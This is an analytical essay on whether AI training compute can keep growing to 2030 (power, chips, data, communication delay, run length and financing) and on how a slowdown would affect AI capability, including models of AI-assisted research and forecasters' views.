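Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on 16,000 Nvidia H100 chips. With cooling and networking, each chip needed about 1,700 watts, for a total of 27 megawatts. The 2030 run would use 5,000 times as much compute. But Epoch AI expected chips to do four times as much computation per watt by then, a coarser number format to double that, and runs to last three times as long. Together, these changes would cut the power needed by a factor of 24, so the run would need roughly 200 times as much power as Llama's. Epoch AI put the total at 6 gigawatts. It thought a single site could supply 1 to 5 gigawatts by 2030, and that developers could get more by linking distant sites.

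Construction is so far ahead of schedule for that projection, in which the study's central estimate was that the best-supplied company could gather 8 gigawatts for one run in 2030. The largest data centres are approaching one gigawatt, and Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record power capacity for a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. If this continued, one site would reach 6 gigawatts around the end of 2028. OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts for all its work at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI cites an internal OpenAI forecast of a "low double-digit" figure in 2027. Companies often miss such forecasts, but OpenAI could meet this one three years late and still have more than 8 gigawatts in total in 2030.

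Developers can solve much of the power problem by spending more. Epoch AI estimated that paying for their own gas plants would add about 20% to the cost of their chips, rising to 40% by 2030. Delays are harder to avoid. In 2024, new transmission lines took about ten years, new power plants waited about five years for a grid connection, and transformers took up to two years to arrive. Companies can avoid some of the delay by generating power on site, since gas and solar plants take less than two years to build. Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt data centre takes about two years to build, so the sites available in late 2028 depend largely on decisions that companies are making now.

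### Chips and memory

The 2024 study estimated that the 2030 run would need almost 20 million H100s or their equivalent in newer chips. If one developer could get a fifth of the world's supply, that supply would have to be about 100 million.

Chip makers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. The total tripled that year, so about 13 million of them were sold in 2025. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of newly sold chips has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At that rate, makers would sell the equivalent of 33 million H100s in 2026 and 83 million in 2027, and the total would pass 100 million in the second half of 2027. The projection for chips was therefore too cautious as well.

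Demand has grown even faster. *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, calls chip production a binding constraint on the growth of AI compute in 2026. The hourly price of renting a chip rose by about 30% this year.

Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* explains why supply responds slowly. One company, TSMC in Taiwan, makes nearly all the processors. Three others make most of the high-bandwidth memory, which quickly feeds data to the processors, and TSMC then joins the two in a step called advanced packaging. A single Dutch firm, ASML, makes the most complex machines in the chain. Output can grow only as fast as the slowest step, which in late 2025 was perhaps memory.

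AI firms also have little room left to expand by taking advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory from other customers, which is quicker than building new production lines. Epoch AI finds that the four largest chip designers used over 90% of the world's supply of both in 2025. Further growth needs new lines, though memory makers can still convert lines that produce ordinary memory. That can make memory more expensive for other products, as demand from AI did for phones, cars and games consoles in 2025.

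The 2.5-fold rate is already much slower than the sixfold growth of 2023. Epoch AI sees signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips. Other suppliers are growing quickly. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPU chips, doubled the computing power it shipped between the second and third quarters of 2026. Developers have also gained speed by moving from 32-bit numbers to 8-bit or 4-bit ones. Each halving roughly doubled a chip's speed, but there is little room to go lower.

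### Training data

The 2024 study estimated that the indexed web holds about 500 trillion tokens of distinct text, about 30 times the largest training set then known. Under Hoffmann's rule, a developer with 30 times the text should also use 30 times the parameters, which takes 900 times the compute. Web text alone would therefore support a training run of about 8 × 10²⁸ FLOP, a little less than half the 2030 projection.

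The largest known training run is still far from needing all the text on the indexed web, about 500 trillion tokens. At 20 tokens per parameter, a pre-training run with as much compute as Grok 4 would use about 40 trillion tokens, a twelfth of that total. If compute kept growing fivefold a year, the text needed would grow 2.2-fold a year (the square root of five) and reach the limit in about three years, in 2028. Reinforcement learning postpones that date because it uses practice problems instead of web text. By Ord's reading, it accounted for about half of Grok 4's compute.

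The amount of useful text is very uncertain. Filtering for FineWeb, a well-known dataset, removed about 85% of the tokens collected. But developers can train on good text several times, and Epoch AI thought that images and video might add as much as all the text on the web. These uncertainties explain why Epoch AI's data estimate spans a factor of more than 1,000.

Models can also write training text. Epoch AI considered a case in which a model uses ten times more compute on each answer to match the quality of a model trained with ten times more compute. Its answers could then serve as training text for that larger model. Producing them would take about as much compute as the training, so the total compute would double, which is less than half a year of growth at the fivefold annual rate. Epoch AI called the calculation very speculative because nobody had shown that the technique worked in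 pre-training at that scale. The technique seems safest in mathematics and programming, where a computer can discard wrong answers.

### Communication delay

More chips can't shorten every part of a training run. A model trains on text in batches, and it has to update its parameters after each batch before starting the next. Within a batch, each layer of the network has to wait for the previous one, and chips that share a layer have to exchange results before they continue. Epoch AI estimated that a layer takes at least 110 millionths of a second when eight chips in one server share it, and about 400 millionths when the work is spread over many servers. Larger batches reduce the number of updates, but beyond a certain size the extra text adds little.

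Linking distant data centres adds further delay. A signal takes about 55 milliseconds to go round an 11,000-kilometre loop of optical fibre, and each update needs two trips, so a 300-day run has time for about 240 million updates. If each update uses 60 million tokens, the model could train on 1.4 × 10¹⁶ tokens, enough for a run of 6 × 10³¹ FLOP, which is 300 times the 2030 projection.

Delay inside clusters could limit training sooner, but even the lowest estimate in the table is 6,000 times Grok 4's compute. CSET took this problem more seriously, partly because some experts doubted that developers could split the work much further. Its example of a very large model used 4,480 chips, while xAI's Colossus has 200,000, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025). Engineers can also reduce the delay with larger servers or more direct connections, so this seems the least urgent of the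 four limits.

### The longest worthwhile run

Longer training runs have accounted for about a third of the growth in training compute. Epoch AI finds that runs have become 1.4 times longer each year since 2020, and expects them to stop lengthening at around nine months because of opportunity cost.

Suppose that a developer wants the best possible model by a fixed date and starts training *d* years earlier. A longer run performs more operations, but it starts with older chips and methods. If these improve exponentially at a rate *g*, the effective compute is proportional to

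*d* × e^(−*gd*)

The best length for a training run, *d*, is 1/*g* years, where *g* is the natural logarithm of the combined yearly improvement in methods and chips. Epoch AI assumes that methods improve threefold a year and that chip performance per dollar grows 1.35-fold, for a combined improvement of 4.05-fold. The natural logarithm of 4.05 is 1.40, so the best length is 1/1.40 = 0.71 years, or 8.6 months. Developers who train for longer would do better to start later, with better methods and chips.

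On the current trend, runs reach this length in May 2027, with an interval from August 2025 to September 2029. The date depends heavily on how fast methods improve. If they improve 2.1-fold a year, the rate Gundlach and colleagues reconstructed, the best length would be 11.5 months, and runs could keep getting longer for about ten more months.

Once runs stop lengthening, fivefold growth falls to 5/1.4, or about 3.6-fold, unless developers add computing power faster than before.

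### One run's share of the world's chips

The largest runs have grown fivefold a year, but the computing power of newly sold chips grows only 2.5-fold. To stay on trend, one run has to take a growing share of the supply. While runs lengthen, part of their growth comes from time instead of chips, so the yearly growth in that share is

(5 / 1.4) / 2.5 ≈ 1.43

and after they stop lengthening it is

5 / 2.5 = 2

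The starting share is uncertain. If sales kept growing 2.5-fold a year from their 2025 level, chip makers sold the equivalent of about 21 million H100s in the year to mid-2026. GPT-6 Astra's 100,000 chips equal about 250,000 H100s, or roughly 1% of those sales. A run that had kept to the trend of fivefold annual growth since GPT-4 would have needed about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP by mid-2026. To finish in six months at a third of top speed, it would have used about 770,000 H100s, or nearly 4% of sales.

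The table assumes that runs stop lengthening in mid-2027.

| Middle of year | Share if 1% in 2026 | Share if 4% in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 1% | 4% |
| 2027 | 1.4% | 6% |
| 2028 | 3% | 11% |
| 2029 | 6% | 23% |
| 2030 | 11% | 46% |
| 2031 | 23% | 91% |
| 2032 | 46% | over 100% |
| 2033 | 91% | over 100% |

Growth would have to slow well before a single training run used all of the world's working AI compute. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10–15% of that compute at the end of 2025, and this included serving customers and running experiments as well as training. If one run could take at most about 20%, the trend would end in late 2030 or early 2031 with the lower starting share, and about two years earlier with the higher one.

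A developer can raise the limit on its training compute by taking a larger share of the world's AI compute. The five best-supplied developers probably used less than half of that compute at the end of 2025. Epoch AI considers a scenario in which OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20% and quadruple their compute each year while the world's supply triples. Their combined share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% in five. After that, their compute can grow only as fast as the world's supply.

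Counting all working chips, instead of one year's sales, lowers every share by about two fifths and delays the break by nine months. Doubling the speed that chips achieve in practice delays it by a year. Neither change prevents the break. Faster growth in chip sales would make a more lasting difference. If sales grew 3.5-fold a year, a run's share would grow only 1.43-fold a year, even after runs stopped getting longer. Slower growth in training compute would also slow the rise in the share, and if compute grew 2.5-fold a year, the share would stay constant.

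The chips for a much larger run already exist. Epoch AI estimates that Colossus 2, the largest known AI data centre, has the computing power of 1.5 million H100s. Running at a third of its top speed, it could complete the 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP run in about three months. If recent runs have fallen below the fivefold trend, the reason may be that developers needed their chips for other work, as OpenAI did in 2025.

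The forum post *Slowdown After 2028* finds that hardware has kept pace. It compares the roughly 24,000 chips that trained GPT-4 with the 400,000 to 500,000 newer chips planned for OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, in 2026. Computing power rises about 160-fold in four years, or 3.55-fold a year, very close to the 3.57-fold (5/1.4) needed to sustain the fivefold trend. The post expects growth to slow after 2028.

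### Why larger projects take longer

Epoch AI also argues in a newsletter that lead times will slow the growth of training compute. It expects investors to pay for smaller increases and check the returns each time, rather than pay for a thousandfold increase all at once without knowing what it will earn. Larger projects take longer to finish, so investors will have to wait longer before each decision.

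| Investment in compute | Main step | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Under $30 million | Renting chips | Almost none |
| $30 million to $1 billion | Buying chips | About 6 months |
| $3 billion | Building a data centre | 1–2 years |
| $10–30 billion | Building a very large data centre or power plant | 2–3 years |
| $30 billion | Upgrading a chip factory | About 2 years |
| $300 billion | Building a new leading-edge chip factory | 4–5 years |

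Epoch AI's best guess is that each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to lead times. When Epoch wrote, OpenAI had over $15 billion worth of compute, and this was growing 2.2-fold a year. At that rate, a trillion-dollar cluster would arrive around 2030, but longer lead times would delay it to about 2035. This argument applies to a company's total compute, so training runs could keep growing fivefold annually for another year or two if the company gave them a larger share.

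Epoch AI acknowledges that builders sometimes work much faster, as when xAI completed the first Colossus in 122 days. Companies can also apply for permits before they have funding. Investors may not need to wait for a new data centre to open if they can estimate from sales of existing models what more compute would earn.

So far, spending has not slowed as the argument predicts. OpenAI plans to spend $50 billion in 2026, about three times what it spent in 2025. Anthropic avoided the building time by renting all of Colossus 1 from xAI. But the industry as a whole can't escape lead times by renting, because somebody has to build the data centres and chip factories first. The argument therefore seems more convincing for the world's supply of compute than for any one company's.

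### Who pays for it

The cost of the largest training runs has grown about 3.5-fold a year. Whether developers can afford this depends on how fast their sales grow. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic's annualised revenue (recent sales scaled up to a full year) rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and was approaching $45 billion by May. Its compute spending was about $3 billion in the first quarter, about $6 billion in the second (a yearly rate of $24 billion), and nearly $10 billion in the third.

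Sales at the May rate would have covered these bills, though Anthropic has other costs and has promised to pay for much more capacity. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) uses the company as a test case and concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle.

But developers have to commit to buying capacity before they know how many customers they will have. According to Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026), a company risks losing money if it buys too much and losing customers if it buys too little. Anthropic had too little in the spring, and paying users ran into usage limits and outages.

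Cloud companies provide most of the money up front. They build the data centres and recover the cost over several years. The Information reports that Nvidia's chief executive has estimated the cost of a gigawatt at up to $50 billion. If OpenAI's forecast for 2027 means 12 gigawatts, it still needed roughly ten more at the end of 2025, which would cost around $500 billion at that price.

The largest builders are running out of spare cash. The Decoder reports that Epoch AI found capital spending at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle growing about 70% a year, while their operating cash flow grows 23%. If these trends continue, capital spending will exceed operating cash flow around the third quarter of 2026. Amazon had $1.2 billion left after capital spending in the year to March, down from about $26 billion a year earlier, according to The Next Web (2026). Alphabet has raised $85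 billion by selling shares, and FactSet (2026) describes a wider shift to borrowing and leasing.

All five companies were still profitable, and all except Oracle held large cash reserves. But future growth depends more on outside investors, who could change their minds faster than a company can finish a data centre. The Information calls capital the main bottleneck in its introduction to a panel of executives from smaller cloud companies. This may well be true for firms that have to build before their customers pay, even if Anthropic can find the money.

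Growth in training compute is harder to sustain over the long run. Epoch AI finds that a dollar spent on AI chips buys 49% more performance each year. If spending grows 70% a year, computing power grows 1.7 × 1.49 ≈ 2.5-fold a year, which matches the growth in chip capacity. AI capital spending is approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of world output, and four more years of 70% growth would bring it to about $8 trillion. For total computing power to grow fourfold a year over the same four years, annual spending would have to reach about $50 trillion, nearly half of current world output.

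The case for continued growth is that AI could earn enough to justify very large investments. The 2024 study noted that employers pay workers about $60 trillion a year, so systems that could do even a tenth of that work might earn trillions. It also suggested that revenue of over $20 billion within a year of a new model's release would help persuade investors. Anthropic's annualized revenue passed that level in early 2026. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* considers it feasible for investment, chips, energy and data to support continued growth until the end of the decade. It lists a change in investor sentiment, tight regulation, and shortages of chips or energy among the most likely causes of a slowdown.

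Growth to 2030 seems plausible on these figures, though probably at less than fivefold a year by then. Beyond that, even 2.5-fold growth would require revenue from AI to fund a large part of the expansion. If spending stopped rising, companies could still add to their stock of chips for years, and each year's purchases would be more powerful than the last.

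## What happens to capability if compute growth slows

Compute has grown quickly throughout the history of large language models, so nobody has observed what a slowdown does to capability. Better methods might keep capability rising, but researchers need compute to find them, so a chip shortage could slow progress on methods as well as growth in compute.

### Why methods might slow down too

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, turn this worry into two equations. The first relates capability to effective compute:

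*Y* = *F*(*A* × *C*)

*Y* is METR's 50% time horizon, *C* is training compute, and *A* is a multiplier for the quality of methods. *F* can be any smooth function. The second equation describes how methods improve:

d*A*/d*t* ∝ *A*^(1−*β*) × *E*^*λ*

*E* is experimental compute, which researchers use to test ideas. The exponent *λ* sets how much extra experiments help, and *β* sets how quickly new ideas get harder to find as methods improve. Economists use the same equation for research in general, usually with the number of researchers in place of *E*. Whitfill and colleagues leave researchers out, so they in effect assume that compute limits AI research.

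Dividing the second equation by *A* gives the growth rate of methods, which is proportional to *E*^*λ*/*A*^*β*. If the top of this fraction grows faster than the bottom, methods improve faster and faster until the bottom catches up. If it grows more slowly, the opposite happens. The growth rate therefore settles where both grow at the same pace:

growth of methods = (*λ*/*β*) × growth of experimental compute

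Now let *γ* be the percentage increase in the time horizon from 1% more effective compute. If training and experimental compute both grow at a rate *g*, then

growth of time horizon = *γ* × (1 + *λ*/*β*) × *g*

From 2019 to 2025, the time horizon doubled about every seven months, and OpenAI's research compute (training plus experiments) also grew at a fairly steady rate. If both rates were constant, *γ* must have been constant, and the horizon's growth rate is a fixed multiple of compute's. If compute grew twofold a year instead of fourfold, its logarithmic growth rate would halve, and the horizon would double every 14 months instead of every seven.

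If methods improved threefold a year regardless, effective compute would keep growing at 41% of its present pace after training compute stopped growing. In this model, that remaining growth also fades, because each new method takes more experiments to find than the last. This happens even if each method saves the same proportion of compute at every scale.

### The test on Llama and Qwen

Whitfill and colleagues tested whether *γ* is constant by comparing models within two open-weight families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models within each family differ in size but hardly at all in method. If *γ* is constant, plotting time horizon against training compute on logarithmic axes should give a straight line with the same slope for each family. They inferred Qwen's horizons from scores on other benchmarks and measured Llama's directly on METR's tasks, though less carefully than METR usually does.

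The 30 data points covered about four orders of magnitude of compute. Once each combination of model family and benchmark had its own starting level, a single shared slope explained 90.6% of the remaining variation (R² = 0.906). The lines flattened somewhat at the top. One possible reason is that Meta trained every size of Llama 3.1 on the same text, which was too little for the largest model. Replacing each model's compute with the smallest amount that would have reached the same loss under Hoffmann's formula raised the R² to 0.949.

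The slope of log time horizon against log training compute was about 0.45, so ten times the compute makes the horizon about 2.8 times as long. If compute grew fivefold each year, the horizon would double annually even without better methods. Treating a long task as a chain of independent steps gives much slower growth, 28% a year.

Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence is still limited. It comes from two families, and a curve with a falling *γ* fits slightly better than a straight line. A larger problem is that the test concerns only the first equation, so a model in which researchers matter more than experiments could pass it just as easily. The claim that progress in methods slows when compute growth slows is still untested.

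### Four years late, or seven

Whitfill and colleagues based their projection on OpenAI's forecast of its compute spending up to 2030, which The Information reported in September 2025. They assumed that spending growth would then stay at its 2029–2030 rate, and that the amount of compute a dollar buys would keep growing at its 2018–2025 rate. Under these assumptions, compute grows about as fast as before until 2028 and more slowly afterwards.

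A one-month time horizon at 50% reliability then arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, it arrives seven years later than under the old trend.

The delay is longer for harder milestones because more of the compute growth they need falls in the slow period. If growth drops to a third of its old rate, a milestone that was one year away arrives two years late, and one that was three years away arrives six years late. If *γ* also falls as compute grows, the delays are longer still, and even a one-week horizon arrives seven years late instead of two.

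### The faster growth since 2024

METR's estimate that the time horizon has doubled every 89 days since 2024 doesn't fit a model with constant growth. Doubling every seven months is 3.3-fold growth a year, while doubling every 89 days is about 17-fold. In the data that Whitfill and colleagues used, OpenAI's research compute grew at nearly the same rate as the time horizon. If their equation still held, growth in research compute should also have sped up to roughly 17-fold a year.

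Compute growth almost certainly didn't speed up sharply. Epoch AI's estimates of OpenAI's spending imply that its research compute grew about 2.7-fold from 2024 to 2025, after adjusting for cheaper computation. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) cite growth of 3.3-fold a year in the world's stock of AI chips. They also warn that little is known about individual models' training compute since 2024, so a sharp rise in some part of it could have gone unnoticed.

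Reinforcement learning is one such part, because its compute grew very quickly from a small base. If this caused the faster growth in the time horizon, that growth should slow towards the pace of total compute as reinforcement learning takes up more of the budget. The time-horizon data also fit another explanation, which is that AI systems have started to speed up AI research. In that case, experimental compute no longer measures all the research effort, and capability could keep growing after compute growth slows.

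The projected dates look too late either way. According to the latest reports, leading models complete tasks about a working week long, and this length doubles every 3.6 months. Month-long tasks are about two doublings away, which would take under eight months at the recent pace. At half that pace, it would take about 15 months, until around the start of 2028. A slowdown that begins in 2028 would come too late to delay month-long tasks at 50% reliability, though it could still delay much longer tasks.

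### When AI systems do the research

Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that their model rules out progress driven by software alone. In an appendix, they add researchers to the second equation, using estimates for OpenAI in which labour accounts for about two thirds of research input and compute for one third. OpenAI's staff has grown 1.6-fold a year. If this continued, halving compute growth would slow growth in the time horizon by about 45% instead of 50%.

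Labour could grow much faster than that if AI systems count as researchers. On the same estimates, if compute stopped growing, research labour would have to grow about 60-fold a year to keep the time horizon doubling every seven months.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that the number of AI systems companies could run at a given level of ability grows 25-fold a year. But that figure includes growth in the hardware used for both training and running models. If hardware were fixed, only the gains from better methods would remain. The paper puts these at about threefold a year, or ninefold with improvements in later training stages, far short of 60-fold.

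The paper's reply would be that AI researchers also get smarter, and that one much better researcher can be worth more than many average ones. It describes a feedback loop in which AI improves the methods used to make AI, and the better AI improves them again. Such a loop can easily die out. Photocopiers sped up the work of the people who designed the next photocopiers, but this didn't lead to runaway improvement in photocopiers. The loop sustains itself only if each doubling of research effort at least doubles the software's performance.

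The paper puts the odds of that at roughly even. It considers a decade in which growth in training compute slows to 2.5-fold a year. Over that decade, effective training compute grows about ten million-fold without the loop and roughly a trillion-fold with it.

### Experiments need chips

The main objection is that AI research is experimental. A million excellent researchers still have to find out whether an idea works, and they would all be waiting for the same chips. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) examines this objection with a formula that economists use for factories:

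*Y* = (½*K*^*ρ* + ½*L*^*ρ*)^(1/*ρ*)

Here *Y* is the pace of progress in AI software, *K* is compute and *L* is the amount of thinking put into research, and each equals 1 today. The parameter *ρ* describes how well thinking can replace compute. When *ρ* is negative, *L*^*ρ* shrinks towards zero as *L* grows, so *Y* cannot exceed (½)^(1/*ρ*). If *ρ* is −0.2, the limit is 2⁵, or 32 times today's pace.

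| *ρ* | Pace with 1,000 times the labour | Pace with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2× | 2× |
| −0.4 | 5× | 6× |
| −0.2 | 10× | 32× |
| −0.1 | 18× | 1,024× |
| 0 | 32× | No limit |

Epoch AI cited an estimate for American manufacturing that corresponds to a *ρ* of −0.4. Estimates for other parts of the economy range from −1.2 to −0.15. If AI research is like manufacturing, even an unlimited number of AI researchers could make software progress at most about six times faster, and the pace would then decline as ideas got harder to find.

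Forethought argues that these estimates are a poor guide. They come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied about twofold, while automation could change it many thousandfold. They also measure the effect of adding workers, not of making workers smarter or faster. In a survey of eight AI researchers, the median guess was that progress would be six times faster if every researcher were as good as a company's best. Better methods also reduce the compute each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more experiments.

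A sceptic might answer that only experiments close in size to the biggest training runs matter, and that fixed hardware allows only a fixed number of those. Forethought replies that methods have kept improving even though the largest runs have grown faster than the supply of chips, so the world can run fewer such experiments than it could ten years ago.

Gundlach and colleagues found that much of the measured improvement came from running a few good methods at ever larger scale. If so, measured progress could stay steady even while the rate of new discoveries falls.

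Forethought chooses a *ρ* between −0.2 and 0, mainly because lower values imply maximum speeds that it finds implausible. This is a judgement about what brilliant researchers could do with today's chips, informed by conversations with people in the field. Cunningham and colleagues report that the one attempt to estimate how well labour replaces compute in AI research was inconclusive.

Forethought's final estimate is a 10–40% chance that software alone could raise effective training compute 100,000-fold in under a year, despite the bottleneck. A much smaller gain would offset a compute slowdown for a time. Based on the table, methods could improve five times as fast as now even at a *ρ* of −0.4, at least until the easier ideas run out.

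### How strong is the loop now?

Cunningham and colleagues try to measure the loop without first settling the value of *ρ*. Better methods make AI more capable, more capable AI adds to research effort, and more research effort improves methods. They multiply the strengths of the three links:

return to research × effect of capability on research effort × effect of methods on capability

If all other inputs, including chips and staff, stay fixed, progress speeds up when the product is above 1, continues at a constant rate when it is exactly 1, and slows down when it is below 1. Growth could therefore last on fixed hardware only if the product is at least 1.

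The return to research is the growth rate of methods divided by the growth rate of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues assume that both grow threefold a year, so the return is 1. They use 6.5 for the effect of methods on capability, which corresponds to 15 points on the ECI for ten times the effective compute. The effect of capability on research productivity must then exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means each extra ECI point has to raise research productivity by more than about 15%.

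They compare this with Anthropic's experience. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI helped engineers at all. By spring 2026, Anthropic's staff estimated that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% per point, compounded. Reaching the threshold would have required a more than ninefold gain.

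Small changes to the inputs can reverse this result. If methods improve tenfold a year, which is Epoch AI's guess for all stages of training, the threshold falls to 7% and the loop is already strong enough. If they improve 2.1-fold a year, the rate that Gundlach and colleagues reconstructed, the threshold rises to 23%.

The fourfold gain is also doubtful. Cunningham and colleagues consider it very likely too high, and technical workers in a METR survey reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. A twofold gain over 16 points would be about 4% per point, below even the lowest of these thresholds.

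A loop below the threshold still partly offsets a slowdown. At 9% per point, its strength is about 0.6, so each improvement leads to another 0.6 times as large, then one 0.36 times as large, and so on. Including the original improvement, the total is 2.5 times its size. Growth would fade if every other input stopped growing, but any remaining growth in compute or staff would have a larger effect than it used to.

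The pace of progress can't show whether the AI self-improvement loop has passed the threshold. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) makes this point with a measure like an epidemic's reproduction number, where the threshold is one new case per existing case. Progress can be fast for other reasons while the measure is below 1, and the measure can pass 1 before anyone notices an acceleration.

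### What the developers report

Much of the evidence for the loop comes from companies describing their own products. Besides the fourfold estimate, Anthropic reports that its engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. It also compared its models' decisions about how to proceed with AI research with human researchers' decisions. Its Mythos Preview model made the better choice 64% of the time, up from 50% for Claude models released in 2025. OpenAI reports that the share of its research compute used to run coding models internally grew 100-fold in six months.

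None of these figures directly measures how much faster research goes. More lines of code may not mean more discoveries, and OpenAI's figure measures the company's spending on AI assistance, not the benefit. People are also poor judges of their own speed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio et al.) cites a study in which experienced programmers believed that AI was making them faster when it was slowing them down by 19%. That study used older tools, so it is better evidence about self-assessment than about current models.

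A METR experiment that Cunningham and colleagues describe measured results more directly, by having AI agents try to speed up the training of nanoGPT. Human contributors' labour costs about $2,500 for each 1% of speed gained. The agents found their first improvements cheaply, but their gains levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run. This suggests that the agents quickly used up the easy ideas, though the agents' curve comes from a single run.

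AI could also speed up only part of the work. Suppose training consists of two necessary steps, each taking half the compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI cut that step's compute to zero, training would still need half as much compute as before, so progress would come in a spurt and then stop. Cunningham and colleagues think such gains are most likely where a computer can check the result, as in programming, and that broader abilities might lag well behind.

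Methods that work only at large scale would not help the loop much on fixed hardware. But Cunningham and colleagues suggest that researchers may have found so many of these methods because growing compute made them worth finding. If compute stayed fixed for years, researchers would have more reason to look for methods that work in small runs.

### What forecasters expect

Bengio and colleagues developed four paths to 2030 with the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). They consider all four plausible but don't give probabilities.

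| Path | What happens to compute | AI in 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | Compute may run short, or investment may drop | Does tasks of several hours unreliably, with much human help |
| Progress slows | Shortages of hardware and energy limit growth | A useful assistant |
| Progress continues | Growth meets no serious limit before 2030 | Completes many month-long professional tasks |
| Progress accelerates | Growth continues or speeds up, and AI helps to develop AI | Matches or surpasses people at cognitive work |

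Even if compute keeps growing, progress could stall because larger training runs stop improving capability or because researchers find no major new methods.

The report is inconsistent about how much compute to expect. It cites forecasts that the largest training runs could grow 125-fold by 2030, but elsewhere says the current trend would lead to 3,000-fold growth. At fivefold growth per year, the first increase would take three years and the second about five.

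Its forecast for software tasks underestimated the pace of progress. It projected that AI would complete tasks of several hours at 80% reliability by 2027, assuming that task length would keep doubling every seven months. By May 2026, METR had measured 3 hours and 6 minutes for Mythos Preview.

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters" (forecasters with strong records on general questions). For *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), it asked when AI would outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical job, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree this had happened before 2100. If it did happen, the median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039. Superforecasters said 2047. The published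 summary includes no assumption about compute.

In an earlier survey of the panel, *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*, the median expert forecast that the world's large data centres would have 92 gigawatts of capacity by the end of 2030, up from 36 in 2024, which is growth of about 17% a year. AI compute could still grow much faster, because chips are becoming more energy-efficient and AI can take a larger share of that capacity.

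The panel's short-term forecasts have also been too low. In late 2025, the median expert expected the best AI to solve 14% of the problems on a difficult programming test in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, though one commenter pointed out that this meant only five of the test's 15 problems. In spring 2026, experts expected the best 80% time horizon to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. METR's figure for Mythos Preview came close to that before the survey ended.

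Fewer forecasters have made numerical estimates of AI speeding up AI research. METR (2025) ran a pilot survey of eight experts and ten superforecasters with the Forecasting Research Institute. The median expert gave a 20% chance that growth in effective compute would triple by 2029, and the median superforecaster gave 8%. With so few respondents, these figures are better read as a sign of disagreement than as precise odds.

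The AI Futures Project, which published the scenario *AI 2027* in 2025, expects much faster change. It forecasts when a leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. One of its forecasters gives this a 60% chance of happening by January 2030, and another expects it around 2027 or 2028. Compute growth is an explicit input to the group's model. The forecasts assume that development goes as fast as technically feasible, so they leave out any slowdown that governments impose.

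This group has erred in the other direction. By its own assessment, AI has progressed at 70–90% of the speed in its scenario. Both track records come from years when compute was growing rapidly, so neither shows how well these forecasters would predict the effects of a slowdown.

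## Whether a capability, once reached, stays available and spreads

A slowdown in compute would delay the next capability but not erase those developers have already reached. Whether people could keep using those capabilities depends on who holds the models and what it costs to run them.

### What a developer pays for once

Training produces a file containing the model's parameters, also called its weights. Chinchilla's 70 billion parameters take up about 140 gigabytes at two bytes each, so they would fit on a laptop. The file would still work if Chinchilla's developer cancelled every future training run or went bankrupt.

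Running the model also takes far less compute than training it. Training a model with *N* parameters takes about 6*N* operations per token, but generating a token takes only about 2*N* because there is no backward pass. Chinchilla, which was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, could therefore generate 4.2 trillion tokens before using as much compute as its training did.

Gains from long reasoning are different because users must pay for the extra computation on every task. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) reports tests of a coding agent at several levels of thinking effort. Given the original description of one software bug, the agent fixed it 47% of the time at low effort and 99% at high effort. Across ten more structured descriptions of the same bug, it succeeded 99.6% of the time, which suggests that clear instructions can sometimes replace long reasoning.

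Reinforcement learning takes compute once, in training, to add skill to a model's weights. But, as Ord and Epoch AI agree, using that skill often requires long outputs, which take compute every time the model runs. If compute became scarce, the owner of a reasoning model would still have the model but might only be able to run it at low effort.

Developers can lower a model's running cost by spending more on training. They can distil a large model into a small one, or train a small model on far more text than Hoffmann's rule recommends. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites an estimate that cutting inference compute tenfold this way takes 10 to 100 times as much training compute. Suppose a model costs $10 million to train and $100 million a year to run. If the cut takes 10 times as much training compute, a developer could spend another $90 million on training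 and save $90 million every year. If it takes 100 times as much, the developer would need 11 years to recover the extra cost. The savings grow with use, so popular abilities are the most likely to end up in small, cheap models, but developers have to pay for the conversion while they still have the money.

### The price of a token and the price of a task

Prices show how quickly a capability becomes affordable, but the answer depends on what one counts. *Token Arena* (2026) gives the cost of a correct answer as

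cost = *p* × *T* / *A*

where *p* is the price per token, *T* the number of tokens per attempt and *A* the share of attempts that succeed. Imagine an old model that charges $10 per million tokens, uses 2,000 tokens per attempt and is right half the time. A correct answer costs 4 cents. A new model charges $6, uses 10,000 tokens and is right 80% of the time, so a correct answer costs 7.5 cents. The price per token has fallen 40%, but the cost of a correct answer has nearly doubled.

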